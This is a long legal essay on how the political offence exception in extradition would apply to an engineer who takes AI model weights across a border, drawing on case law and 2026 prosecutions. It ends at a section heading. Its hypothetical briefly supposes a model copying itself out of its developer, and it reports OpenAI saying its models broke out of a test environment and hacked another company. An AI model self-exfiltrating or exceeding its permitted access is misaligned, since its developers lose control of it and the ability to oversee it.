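# The political offence exception in extradition and demands for the return of stolen AI model weights

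## What is the dispute, and which legal requests would it produce?

Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. Most extradition treaties contain a political offence exception, under which a state does not surrender a person for an offence that it regards as political. Courts have developed the exception over nearly two centuries, largely in cases about rebels, exiles and assassins, and no court has had to apply it to someone who took an artificial intelligence (AI) model across a border. Such a case would still depend on questions that courts and governments have faced before: whether a motive can make an ordinary crime political, whether stolen things must be returned when the thief is not surrendered, and which state's law determines what kind of thing the thief took.

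### One case in three versions

Suppose an engineer at an AI company copies the file containing the company's most capable model and takes the copy abroad. The country where the engineer arrives has a law that protects such models as minds, so nobody there may delete or trade them. The country the engineer left, the requesting state, asks for both the engineer and the file. The sheltering state, which treaties call the requested state or the requested party, must answer because both are on its territory.

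Much depends on who took the weights. The engineer may have acted alone to protect the model, believing that it could suffer and that the company was about to erase or retrain it. Or the taker may have been an agent of the sheltering state, whose government wanted the model for its own use. In that case, the law on protected minds might reflect sincere concern or be a cover. Or the model may have copied itself out, with no human taker, and the copy may now be running on computers in the sheltering state. Later sections return to all three versions, because an argument that works for the engineer can fail for the agent and make no sense for the model.

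The case is hypothetical, but parts of it have some basis in fact. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". An employee could easily hold a firmer view. On models acting without human direction, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI said its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company.

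### What is in the file

A current AI model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern with an enormous set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the answers are good. After that, the weights stay fixed and sit in a file like any other data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines weights as "the learned parameters of trained models". A 2024 RAND study describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities.

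The calculation is y = f(x, w), where x is the user's text, y is the answer, f is the pattern of multiplications and additions, and w is the weights. f is a comparatively short program, and much of what goes into such programs is common knowledge among engineers. The company's money went into producing the weights. Two models with the same f and different w can differ completely in the information they contain and how they behave.

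This is why anyone who holds the file can run the model with a compatible program and, for a large model, many specialised chips. The holder does not need the training data, months of training or the company's permission. The company cannot remotely switch off a copy running on somebody else's machines.

The company still has the original file, and its service runs as before. But it is no longer the only holder, and it has lost the file's secrecy and control over what people do with the model. "Return" is therefore an odd word for whatever the requesting state wants, since handing over one copy does not show that no others exist.

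Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish a model's weights from algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind it. Weights can be stored on secured servers as a discrete digital object, while insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A government can therefore describe a particular set of weights exactly when it asks another government to return them, but it cannot ask for the return of what the engineer remembers. The same study points out that access to weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a sheltering state that keeps the file may learn more from it than how to run one model.

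### Three demands, under different rules

The requesting state wants the person who took the weights extradited and the weights returned, and the company has its own interest. These three interests lead to separate proceedings, and a refusal in one does not decide the others.

To seek the extradition of the engineer who took the weights, the requesting state sends a description of the offence, a warrant and often some evidence. In most legal systems, a court in the sheltering state then checks whether the request meets the legal conditions, and a minister makes the final decision. The court does not decide whether the engineer is guilty. Under settled law, a state has no general duty to extradite without a treaty, although some states' statutes allow it.

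Dual criminality is the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both states, usually one that carries at least a year or so in prison. Courts generally compare the conduct, not the names of the offences, so the requirement can be met even if one country prosecutes the taking of weights as theft of trade secrets and the other as misuse of a computer. The request is much less likely to succeed if the sheltering state regards the conduct as lawful.

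Under the rule of speciality, the requesting state may try a surrendered person only for the offence for which they were surrendered, unless the sheltering state agrees to more. Without this rule, a government could obtain the engineer on a charge of theft and then try them for espionage or treason, which the sheltering state might well have treated as political. Treaties usually lift the limit if the person has had a fair chance to leave after the case and has stayed.

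The requesting state can also ask the other government for the stolen weights, by two possible routes. The first is the extradition treaty itself, which commonly requires a state to hand over property, meaning evidence and the fruits of the crime, along with the person. The second is mutual legal assistance, in which states help each other with criminal cases in ways other than surrendering a person, such as questioning witnesses, searching premises, seizing evidence and, under some treaties, returning stolen articles. These requests go through an office that each government designates, and they usually fall under separate treaties with their own grounds for refusal. The requesting state may therefore still have an argument for the weights even if it fails to get the engineer extradited.

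**The company's claim.** The company can bring a civil suit, at home or in the sheltering state, against the engineer or whoever now holds the copy. It would probably seek damages and an order to stop using the weights and delete them. The political offence exception does not apply to such a suit, because it limits cooperation between states over crime, not private claims. However, a judgment won at home takes effect in the sheltering state only if a court there recognises it. If the company sues in the sheltering state instead, it has to ask for the deletion of something that local law protects. No court has had such a request, so how one would respond is inference.

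The three versions of the case differ in who, if anyone, could answer these demands. All of the demands apply to an engineer who acted from conscience. If a government's agent took the weights, the requesting state is asking that government to hand over someone it sent, and many states refuse to extradite their own nationals whatever the offence. The government is also likely to hold the weights, and foreign states are immune from many civil suits, although the exceptions vary from country to country. If the model copied itself out, there is nobody to extradite unless a human helped. The requesting state can still demand the weights, but the sheltering state sees this as a demand to hand over the fugitive, which is the model itself.

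### How things stand in late 2026

The hypothetical case requires both a theft of model weights and a state that protects an AI model as a mind. There is no clear real example of either.

The better documented legislation denies AI legal protection. Four US states have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. At least one headline hints at the opposite approach. The references for *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, include a Financial Times piece titled "Javier Milei: Argentina invites AI to free itself". The headline is thin evidence of what Argentine law provides, and an invitation would not have the force of a statute. A sheltering state that wanted to refuse extradition on this ground would need a rule its courts could apply.

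No company or government appears to have publicly confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current ability). Accusations of model theft are common, but the most prominent concern a different act, distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, defines this as training a second model on the outputs of a first so that it learns to replicate the first one's knowledge and capabilities. In April 2026 the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models this way, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

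In the notation above, the rival asks the model many questions x, collects the answers y, and trains its own weights v until its model g(x, v) gives similar answers. The rival never sees w. It ends up with a different file that behaves like the original in some respects but not all. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation transfers a model's capabilities without its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

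The most detailed official accusation came in September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Moonshot AI allegedly used a large amount of output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. In their summary, the agencies describe the wrong as unauthorised access, through intermediaries and shared subscriptions, in breach of the American companies' terms of use, and do not accuse the six firms of taking a weights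 file.

The agencies' dates are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it drew on includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Such an error matters little in a warning to industry, but an extradition request must state when and where the offence took place, so a defence lawyer would challenge the discrepancy first.

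Even if every allegation is true, distillation gives the requesting state a much weaker basis for the demands described above. There is no copied file to deliver, because the rival produced its weights through its own training. Breach of terms of use is primarily a contract matter, and whether it is also a crime depends on the law of each country, which makes dual criminality harder to establish. Distillation also would not help an engineer who wanted to save a model, because the original stays where it was.

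The real case nearest to the engineer's involves an employee, a foreign state and a possible flight, but again no weights. In October 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced the FBI's arrest of an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, a Saudi national, of hiding a recorder in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings. He is charged with interception of oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, and that he was "mere days" from leaving for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers answer that he had bought his family's tickets more than two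 weeks before the alleged bugging, for a stay during his paternity leave, and meant to come back. The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) reports that a court ordered his detention, which does not decide whether he is guilty.

The officials who announced the arrest spoke of national security and a race for superintelligence, but the charge was an ordinary one about a listening device. Officials of the requesting state in the example case would be tempted to speak the same way, and a defence lawyer in the sheltering state would quote every such speech as evidence that the prosecution is political.

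In arguing for detention, prosecutors also noted that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. If a suspect in that position had reached Riyadh, the American government could have asked for him, but the answer would have depended on Saudi law and goodwill. The example case assumes that its two states have an extradition treaty with a political offence exception. Without a treaty, the requesting state would have no right to the engineer that an exception could defeat.

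## What is a political offence, and who decides?

Treaties that forbid extradition for a political offence almost never define the term, so courts have had to define it, and courts in different countries have done so differently. Whether an offence counts as political also depends on who decides, which under most treaties is the state where the fugitive is. In the example case, that state has already taken the model's side by law.

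### From surrendering rebels to sheltering them

Rulers first used extradition against their enemies. Extradition treaties go back to the 13th century BC, and the earliest ones covered people who had fled after political or religious crimes. Sovereigns made little effort to recover common criminals from abroad. The modern rule is almost exactly the reverse, with states returning common criminals but not political offenders.

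Attitudes began to change after the French Revolution. In *Safe Havens for Rebels*, a review of Jenny Huangfu Day's history of Chinese fugitives, Biberman (2026) links this change to the idea that sovereignty lies with the people, who may remove a government that abuses its power. On that view, a rebel could be an honourable citizen. Belgium, which had won independence by revolution in 1830, passed the first law against extraditing political offenders in 1833 and put the same rule into a treaty with France a year later. In *The resurrection of the political offence exception to extradition in UK law*, Arnell and Walker (2024) date the exception's acceptance as a principle of international law to the 1850s.

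Belgium soon narrowed its rule. Two men had tried to assassinate Napoleon III, and Belgian law was an obstacle to surrendering them to France. In 1856 the Belgian parliament therefore added a clause stating that an attack on the life of a foreign head of state is not a political offence. Many later treaties contain a version of this "attentat clause".

Britain had long sheltered political refugees but had made few extradition treaties. Attorney General Robert Collier told the House of Commons in 1870 that governments had avoided making them for fear of having to surrender these refugees. The Extradition Act of that year barred surrender for any offence "of a political character". It also barred surrender if the fugitive could prove that the foreign government really wanted to punish him for such an offence. Parliament had tried to define the phrase, found this too hard, and left the definition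 to the courts.

When the exception is undefined, fugitives have a reason to describe themselves in ways that fit it. Biberman's example is Sun Yat-sen, who led a failed rising in Canton in 1895 and later became the first president of the Chinese republic. In exile he presented the rising as a liberal revolution inspired by Christianity and the British Empire, although it had drawn on secret societies and hostility to the Manchu dynasty. Later, affiliation with his groups alone could be enough for British authorities to recognise someone as a political offender.

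British generosity had limits, however. Officials increasingly called revolutionaries terrorists once they took up dynamite and some of them turned against the empire itself. The exception stayed in the British statute book until 2004, so Biberman overstates the case for Britain in writing that the Western powers abandoned it in the early 20th century. But officials and judges became less willing to apply it well before it was repealed.

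### Why a state would refuse

The 19th-century arguments for the exception are still the ones in use, but they do not all protect the same people.

One argument for the exception is that people have a right to resist their government, sometimes by breaking its laws. Some writers add that political crimes harm only the structure of government and so have no real victims. Arnell and Walker, who want the exception back in British law, reject this because attacks on a government can cause economic damage and instability. The argument from resistance suits a dictatorship much better than a state where the fugitive could have campaigned and voted, but the traditional exception does not distinguish between the two.

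Another reason for the exception is neutrality. Returning rebels helps one side in another country's conflict, so a state that refuses can claim to be staying out of it. But Arnell and Walker point out that refusing can also look like taking sides. The claim to neutrality would be especially weak in the example case, because the sheltering state has a law on the question in dispute.

The remaining argument for the exception is that the trial may be unfair, because in a political case the state is both the victim of the crime and the prosecutor. This argument applies even to people whose cause has no merit. Human rights law now provides some of the same protection in Europe, where a state may not extradite someone who faces a flagrant denial of a fair trial, so some lawyers consider the exception unnecessary there. But "flagrant" is a hard standard to meet, and people who oppose extradition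 for peaceful dissent may object to the surrender itself, however fair the trial would be.

### Two rules in one article

The standard European text is the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Extradition* (1957). Article 3(1) requires a state to refuse a request if it regards the offence as political or as connected with a political offence. Article 3(2) requires refusal even for an ordinary crime if the state has "substantial grounds for believing" that the request was made to prosecute or punish a person for their race, religion, nationality or political opinion, or that the person's position might suffer for any of those reasons.

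Articles 3(1) and 3(2) are separate protections. The first depends on what the fugitive did, and the second, which lawyers often call the discrimination clause, depends on what the requesting government is doing. A rebel who stormed a barracks may have committed a political offence even if a fair judge would try him. An opposition leader who stole public money has committed an ordinary crime, but the request may still be a pretext if prosecutors overlook similar thefts by the government's allies.

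The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the European Convention on Extradition* (1957) confirms that Article 3(1) leaves the requested state to decide whether an offence is political. If the state considers it political, it must refuse extradition. Otherwise, it must extradite, provided the Convention's other conditions are met. Some delegations disliked being bound to refuse, and the drafters allowed governments to enter reservations on this point.

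The article limits the exception in two ways. It repeats the attentat clause for heads of state and their families, but not for ministers, and it leaves intact any duties under other multilateral treaties, such as the Genocide Convention. But the words "connected with a political offence" widen the exception. In 1966 Sean Bourke helped the Soviet spy George Blake escape from a London prison, out of friendship and with no communist sympathies. Britain asked Ireland to extradite him. In 1973 the Irish Supreme Court refused, holding that the connected offence did not itself have to be political. The judges relied partly on the Convention's drafting history, which had influenced the Irish statute.

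The United Nations' *Model Treaty on Extradition* (1990) is a template that is not binding until two states adopt its wording. Its Article 3 makes both the political offence and the discriminatory request mandatory grounds for refusal, adds ethnic origin, sex and status to the list of forbidden reasons, and contains no attentat clause. The political offence ground also depends on how the offence "is regarded" by the state answering the request.

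In the state asked to extradite, different people may decide whether the offence is political and whether the request is a pretext. American courts decide whether the offence is political but, under the rule of non-inquiry, leave the requesting government's motives and the fairness of its courts to the Secretary of State. In Britain, a judge decides whether the request is a pretext.

### The incidence test

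Pure political offences, such as treason, sedition and espionage, target only the state, and courts seldom struggle with them. The disputes concern relative political offences, which are ordinary crimes tied to a political struggle. An engineer charged with stealing model weights would have to argue that the alleged theft was a relative political offence.

English judges established an influential test for political offences in *Re Castioni* (1891). A crowd in the Swiss canton of Ticino had risen against the cantonal government and broken into the municipal palace at Bellinzona, where Angelo Castioni shot a member of the government, Luigi Rossi. Switzerland asked Britain to extradite Castioni. The court refused, holding that a crime is political if it was incidental to and formed part of a political disturbance. This became known as the incidence test, and British judges later applied a version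 of it in refugee law.

Three years later an anarchist lost under the same approach. France wanted Théodule Meunier for bombings at a Paris café and a barracks. In *Re Meunier* (1894) the court read the test as requiring two or more parties, each trying to impose a government of its own choice. Anarchists wanted no government at all, and the judges saw their violence as directed mainly at ordinary citizens. Meunier was sent back to France even though his motive was political in the ordinary sense, so the case established early that a political motive alone does not make an offence political.

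British courts loosened the test during the Cold War. In *Kolczynski* (1954), seven Polish sailors had taken over their ship and brought it to England. Poland was not in revolt, but the court protected them because they had acted to escape political persecution and would be punished for a political crime if they returned. The House of Lords set out the limits of this approach in *Schtraks* in the early 1960s. Israel wanted Shalom Schtraks for his part in hiding his nephew so that the boy would have a strictly Orthodox upbringing. The affair had caused a major political controversy in Israel, but the Lords refused to treat the offence as political because Schtraks was not trying to change the country's government or policy. Viscount Radcliffe said that the fugitive had to be "at odds with the state" that wanted him, on an issue connected with its political control or government.

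American courts have kept the requirement of an uprising and made it stricter. In the leading case, *Quinn v. Robinson* (1986), Britain requested the extradition of William Quinn, an American, for the murder of a London police constable and for conspiracy in an Irish Republican Army bombing campaign. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that there was an uprising in Northern Ireland but found none in England, where the crimes took place, and allowed the extradition.

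The court's formulation of the test has lasted. As the Ninth Circuit restated it in *Al-Nouri v. Rubio*, a recent decision, the fugitive must show that

- there was an uprising with a certain level of violence;
- the violence occurred in the territory where those rising up lived, and the offence took place there too;
- the fugitive was trying to change the form of government under which he lived;
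- the offence had a causal or ideological connection with the uprising.

Under *Quinn*, it is enough that the rebels wanted to change their government. Judges do not ask whether they had good reasons or used acceptable methods. This keeps judges from ruling on the merits of foreign revolutions, but it also means that the exception does not protect someone who acts for an admirable cause when there is no uprising.

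Other American judges do look at methods. In *Ordinola v. Hackman* (2007), Peru sought the extradition of a former member of the Colina Group, an army death squad, for killings during the war against the Shining Path guerrillas. The killings included the massacre of fifteen people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima. The Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that there had been an uprising. It treated a political motive as necessary but not sufficient for the exception, and held that killing these unarmed civilians was not incidental to suppressing the revolt.

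*Al-Nouri* shows how the American test works when the evidence is disputed. Iraq accuses Ali Al-Nouri, an Iraqi-born American citizen, of leading an al-Qaeda group in Fallujah that murdered two police officers in 2006. Nobody disputed that a violent Sunni insurgency was under way. Al-Nouri's expert, law professor Haider Ala Hamoudi, argued that the careful assassination of police officers was the hallmark of that insurgency, whatever the killers called themselves. The American government's expert, Craig Whiteside of the Naval War College, replied that al-Qaeda in Iraq had foreign leaders, wanted a caliphate across several countries, and fought the local insurgents as well as the state.

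The extradition court believed Whiteside, and the Ninth Circuit upheld its decision. The judges based their decision on whose struggle the murders had served, because under *Quinn* the exception does not cover international terrorism. Al-Nouri objected that no evidence showed he personally wanted a caliphate. The court answered that the exception is a defence, which he had to prove. A fugitive therefore loses if there is no evidence on motive. In line with the division of labour described above, the district court declined to consider his complaints about Iraqi justice because of the rule of non-inquiry.

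### Whose state, and how much harm?

The House of Lords added a condition in *Cheng v Governor of Pentonville Prison* (1973), holding by three votes to two that an offence has a political character only if the fugitive was opposing the state that requests extradition. Tzu-tsai Cheng had taken part in an attempt to kill Taiwan's vice premier in New York. When the United States sought his extradition, he argued that the crime was part of a struggle over Taiwan. He did not meet the condition because he was opposing Taiwan, and the United States was only where the attack took place. The decision matters to anyone who acts against a private company, because a court that follows *Cheng* will ask how the requesting state was involved in the dispute.

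Swiss courts weigh the political elements of the crime against the ordinary ones and protect the fugitive only if the political elements predominate. In the *Kavić* case (1952), crew members of a Yugoslav airliner diverted a domestic flight to Switzerland to escape the communist government. The Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, refused to extradite them. It reasoned that the ideal behind an act must be strong enough to excuse the harm to private interests, and that here the harm was modest and the wish for freedom serious. In *Ktir* (1961), France wanted a member of the Algerian National Liberation Front for killing a fellow member whom the movement suspected of treason. The tribunal allowed extradition because it found the killing out of proportion to its political purpose.

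This test is the most popular among academics, and it gives a peaceful act of conscience the best chance of qualifying, because a court can count restraint in the fugitive's favour. Its results are uncertain, however, since judges have to assess the value of a political ideal. An American court applying *Quinn* to the Yugoslav crew would have rejected their claim at the first condition, because there was no uprising.

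French courts have often asked which right the crime injured. Under this test, an offence is political if it harms the political organisation of the state, and the offender's motive does not make it political. In the *Gatti* case (1947), a French court allowed a man's extradition to San Marino for an attack on a local communist because the attack, though driven by political hatred, had injured a private person and not San Marino's constitution. French courts have not applied this test consistently. After the Second World War they refused to extradite Belgians who had collaborated with the Germans. In 1975 a French court considered motive instead, and treated two Americans' hijacking of an American airliner as political because one of them had demanded to go to Hanoi during the Vietnam War.

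### What is left of the exception

The exception shrank mainly because of terrorism. The 1977 European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism bars states from treating crimes such as hijacking, kidnapping and bombing as political in extradition requests between parties, although it allows reservations. Arnell and Walker count 46 parties. Britain was one of the convention's keenest supporters because foreign courts had used the exception to protect Irish republican fugitives. In 1985, Britain and the United States agreed to limit the exception between them to non-violent acts.

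The European Union went further in 2002, when its members adopted the European arrest warrant and dropped the exception altogether. Under the warrant, courts surrender people to each other with few grounds for refusal. The idea was that democracies bound by the same human rights rules had no need to protect fugitives from one another. Britain's Extradition Act 2003 then removed the exception for requests from every country, including those outside the European scheme. Arnell and Walker stress that no international obligation required Britain to go so far.

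The political offence exception still survives in many treaties. Lawyers for Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, told an English court that Britain had ratified extradition treaties with 158 other countries and that 156 of these had such an exception. It has also partly returned between Britain and the EU. Their 2020 trade agreement rules out refusals on political grounds, but lets a state opt out for offences other than terrorism and the crimes listed in the 1977 European Convention on the Suppression of Terrorism. By September 2024, twelve EU members had said they would apply an exception.

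A political offence exception in a treaty is of little use to a fugitive who cannot invoke it in court. The United States sought Julian Assange's extradition from Britain on 18 charges for obtaining and publishing classified documents. Most were under the Espionage Act, and espionage is a textbook political offence. Article 4 of the treaty between the two countries forbids extradition for political offences. But in January 2021 a district judge ruled that she could not apply that article, because Parliament had removed the exception from the statute and the treaty gave Assange no rights of his own.

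In *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024), the High Court of Justice considered it unarguable that a person could rely on a treaty's political offence exception if Parliament had not enacted it. In Britain the government makes treaties and Parliament makes law, so a treaty changes nobody's domestic rights until Parliament enacts it. Assange's lawyers then tried to read the exception into section 81 of the Extradition Act 2003, the British discrimination clause. The court replied that prosecution for a political opinion and extradition for a political offence are "separate concepts", and that Parliament had kept only the rule on the first.

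Assange's case under section 81 also failed. The court was willing to assume that he had acted from political conviction and had exposed state involvement in serious crimes. But this was evidence of his motive, and section 81 concerns the requesting government's purpose. An American prosecutor had sworn that the charges were about the alleged crimes, and Assange's lawyers did not accuse him of dishonesty. An engineer who took model weights may likewise convince everyone that he wanted to save a mind and still fail to show that the requesting state is punishing him for his opinions.

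The court was more receptive to Assange's other arguments, including that he might be prejudiced at trial because he was not an American. It asked for diplomatic assurances on that point and on the death penalty. The case ended in June 2024 when he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to the 62 months he had already served, so no higher British court ruled on the missing exception. The result could well be different in countries where treaties take effect directly as national law. American courts, for example, routinely apply the political offence clauses in treaties directly.

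The British position is odd because Article 4 is a promise between two governments. When Britain breaches it by extraditing someone to the United States, the only other party is the government that requested the extradition, which is very unlikely to complain.

Arnell and Walker would restore a narrower exception, which they call a constitutionalism bar. The offence would have to be directed against a public authority, without serious violence, private gain or a breach of international law. A judge would then decide whether the fugitive's motives made it in the interests of justice to refuse extradition. The motives that count are defending the rule of law, human rights or democracy. This is nearly the opposite of *Quinn*, under which the reasons for a rebellion are irrelevant. The bar would help peaceful dissidents who are not part of an uprising, but judges would have to decide which political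 causes are liberal enough to deserve protection. Arnell and Walker expect it to succeed rarely, and do not claim that Assange would have qualified. They also concede that "directed against a public authority" may be hard to apply, for instance to an attack on a private telecommunications network on which the state depends.

### When the government decides for itself

A state that wants to keep a fugitive may not need the exception, because it can grant asylum instead. A recent example is Hungary's treatment of Zbigniew Ziobro, Poland's justice minister until 2023. Polish prosecutors accuse him of 26 offences, most of them connected with a fund for victims of crime whose money allegedly went to political allies. He calls this a vendetta by the government that replaced his. In January 2026 he announced that Hungary had given him asylum, according to Reuters' *Hungary grants former minister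 from fellow EU member Poland asylum* (2026). According to EU statistics cited in DW's *Hungary* (2026), only ten people received refugee or protection status there in 2025.

Because both countries are in the EU, Hungary could not refuse surrender by calling the offences political, so its parliament changed the law on arrest warrants. The legal scholar Petra Bárd explains in *Ziobro's Asylum in Hungary* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that from January 2026, Hungarian courts had to treat a warrant from the country a recognised refugee had fled as a serious violation of that person's fundamental rights, and refuse it. Asylum then blocked surrender almost automatically, and the real decision moved from judges to the government.

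Bárd considers the asylum itself a breach of EU law. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, member states must presume that an asylum claim by another member's citizen is manifestly unfounded, and must tell the Council of the EU at once if they consider one anyway. She inferred that Hungary had not told the Council, but she appears to be mistaken. The Asylum Information Database's *National protection statuses and return procedure* records that on 23 December 2025 Hungary informed the Council, without giving names, that it had recognised two more Poles as refugees. Her objection about the presumption remains, and she sees no credible sign that Ziobro faces persecution.

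This kind of protection can end when the government that granted it loses power. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had promised to send Ziobro back to Poland. On the day Magyar took office, Ziobro flew to the United States. Týden.cz's *Polsko požádalo Spojené státy o vydání obžalovaného exministra spravedlnosti* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he got his visa after the American deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, intervened. Hungary's new government then revoked his refugee status, according to a Polish announcement reported in Reuters' *Hungary revokes refugee status of fugitive minister, Poland says* (2026). On 27 July, Poland asked the United States to arrest and extradite him for 19 of the 26 alleged acts, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zbigniew Ziobro wróci z USA?* (2026).

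The extradition treaty between the United States and Poland contains a political offence exception. Under existing case law it should not help Ziobro, because there was no uprising in Poland to which the misuse of a victims' fund could have been incidental. But if a court found him extraditable, the case would go to the Secretary of State, who may still refuse. The Secretary's deputy reportedly helped Ziobro enter the United States.

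## Would taking model weights count as a political offence?

Taking model weights would probably not count as a political offence if the requesting state chooses its charge carefully. A court applying the political offence exception starts from the offence named in the request, which the requesting state decides. Anyone who copies a company's most capable model and leaves the country with it has probably broken several laws, so prosecutors have a choice of charges.

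### The choice of charge

American federal law offers five obvious charges. In outline:

| Charge | What prosecutors must show | Who suffers the wrong | Maximum prison term per count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | The taker meant the secret to benefit someone else economically and knew this would harm its owner | The company | 10 years |
| Computer intrusion | The taker entered a system, or part of one, without permission | The system's owner | Usually 5 years for a first offence |
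| Economic espionage | The taker stole a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government | The company and the state | 15 years |
| Breach of export controls | The taker wilfully sent a controlled item abroad without a licence | The state | 20 years |
| Espionage | The taker passed defence information to a foreign government, to help it or to harm the United States | The state | Life, or death in some cases |

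The more a charge concerns harm to the state, the easier it is to call the offence political. Espionage is a pure political offence, so someone charged with it does not have to prove an uprising or a worthy motive. The requesting state is also the alleged victim, which French courts have often required, and it is easier to argue that the accused was opposing that state, as *Cheng* requires.

A careful prosecutor would therefore charge plain theft and leave national security out of the extradition papers. The rule of speciality would normally prevent prosecutors from adding espionage after the surrender, but they can revise the charges before they send the full request. British police arrested Daniel Andreas San Diego, an American wanted for bombing two companies, in Wales on 25 November 2024. According to Westminster Magistrates' Court's *Government of the United States of America v Daniel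 Andreas San Diego* (2026), American prosecutors obtained a new indictment eight days later and sent the full request on 19 December.

Theft is harder to prove against an engineer who acted from conscience than against one who wanted money. The federal trade-secret statute requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and the engineer may only have wanted to keep the model from being erased. Prosecutors could reply that a free copy of a valuable model benefits whoever receives it, but no court has decided the question. A charge of computer intrusion may also fail, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to open a file do not commit that federal offence by opening it for a forbidden purpose.

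Economic espionage may fit the engineer better, because the benefit to the foreign government does not have to be economic. If the engineer gave the weights to a public agency that protects models, prosecutors would be tempted to use this charge, but that would make the case look more political. State law is a safer alternative. California, for example, punishes knowingly copying computer data without permission, whatever the motive, and the federal government can send an extradition request on a state's behalf.

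### Linwei Ding and the missing government

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows the risk that prosecutors will add the more serious charge of economic espionage later. Ding copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software that Google uses to train large models, though apparently no weights. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, then replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan*). If another country had surrendered Ding on the first indictment, the rule of speciality would have been an obstacle to trying him on the espionage counts.

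A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. The government's evidence of a link to China included his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he promised to help the country reach an international level of computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. But Ding had uploaded the files between spring 2022 and spring 2023, and the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. Judge Vince Chhabria said at a hearing that it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent during the uploads from what he did later, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

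On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage but left the seven theft convictions in place. He found no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with its government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

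An extradition court would not have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it might have allowed the espionage counts. But those counts would have given Ding grounds to argue that his offence was political, which theft charges alone would not have done, and in the end they added nothing to his punishment.

### When the weights are a controlled export

The American government can quickly make a company's model a matter of national security, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos and Fable models, even to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them, Reuters reported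 in the Miami Herald. He rescinded the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Most of the legal argument about the order concerned people who use a model over the internet and never receive its weights. The government's case is stronger when someone takes the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology, but doubts that a chat with the model is.

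If an engineer had taken the Fable weights abroad during those eighteen days, prosecutors could therefore have charged an export offence as well as theft. They would have had to prove that the engineer acted wilfully, which is difficult when the order began as a confidential letter to the employer. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so an engineer who left after that date would have found it harder to claim not to have known about the order.

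In an extradition request, however, the export charge would greatly help the defence, because it rests entirely on the state's security and the company's consent would not be a defence to it. The engineer's lawyers could also point to the political quarrel around the order. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and that, from Anthropic's point of view, it could look like part of a vindictive campaign. Such a campaign, if there was one, was against the company, so it would not prove hostility to an employee who stole from the company, but it would make the case harder to present as an ordinary private theft.

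### The engineer who acted alone

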